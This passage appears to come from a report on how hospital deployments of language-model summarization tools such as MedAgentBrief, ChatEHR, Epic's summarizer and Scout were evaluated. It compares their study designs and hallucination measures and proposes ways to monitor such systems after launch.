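To measure the effect of retrieval or a structured summary, a study has to compare the same model on the same patients with and without it. None of the studies done during hospital use made this comparison.

| System | How the model gets the record | Comparison for errors or quality | Who or what looked for errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedAgentBrief | Admission and progress notes, one after another | None | Physicians who chose to comment |
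| ChatEHR | Selected data loaded into the context window | The same system's pilot | Retrieval and an LLM judge |
| Epic's tool at UC San Diego | Notes up to a token limit | None | Physicians who commented |
| Scout | Search by an agent | Staff using the record without Scout | Blinded physicians, plus an LLM judge |

The table's figures for MedAgentBrief and ChatEHR aren't directly comparable. MedAgentBrief's 2% is the share of summaries in which a doctor reported a hallucination, while ChatEHR's 0.73 is the average number that software flagged in each summary. The models, patients and tasks also differed, so the figures can't show that working through the notes in stages is safer than loading the record at once.

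The Scout study has the strongest design of the four. Twenty staff members from seven specialties each completed ten tasks in random order, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record software. They averaged 6.0 minutes per task with Scout and 9.7 with the ordinary software. Physicians rated the answers on an 11-point scale without knowing which method had produced each one. Answers produced with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness, while the differences in accuracy (0.20) and relevance (0.05) were small enough to be due to chance.

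That is good evidence that the tool helps people find information. But the staff checked Scout's output before submitting it, so the scores measure the staff and the model together. The trial also compared Scout only with no AI. The same model might have done as well with the whole record in its context window, but testing that would have required a third group.

UCLA's randomized trial of Epic's outpatient summarizer has a similar limitation. It compares clinicians with and without the tool, measuring their workload but not errors in the summaries. The trial began on 23 February 2026, and UCLA expected it to end in May, according to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry. That entry dates from March and contains no results.

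A hospital could isolate the safeguard's effect during normal use without putting patients at extra risk. The software would write two drafts for each patient, one with the safeguard and one without, and show the doctor only the version that had done better in earlier tests. Reviewers would later compare both drafts with the patient's whole record. Running the software would cost twice as much, but Shah and colleagues put ChatEHR's model costs at $0.16 per query, so the reviewers' time would be the main expense.

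### Testing after launch

Once a system is in use, a hospital should review a random sample of all its drafts, including those that doctors rejected. The reviewers need each draft as the model wrote it, because a doctor's corrections would hide the model's errors.

Reviewing ten drafts a week is enough to detect a sudden decline but not a small one. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 5%, the 40 drafts reviewed over four weeks would have an 87% chance of including at least one such error (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 33%.

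Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can reveal some changes much sooner. Shah and colleagues do this for ChatEHR's automated tasks whenever a model changes. They also extract some patients' data again and compare it with the stored copy, which can reveal that the hospital's software has stopped delivering a type of document. The fixed test set should include the records with planted faults, since an updated model might write better prose but become worse at reporting a contradiction.

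Each new task also needs its own test. In two early Stanford pilots, physicians judged two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, while only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. The same hospital switched MedAgentBrief off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its record-software supplier. The ten-week pilot's results don't show how well the replacement works, so the new tool needs its own comparison on the same patients.
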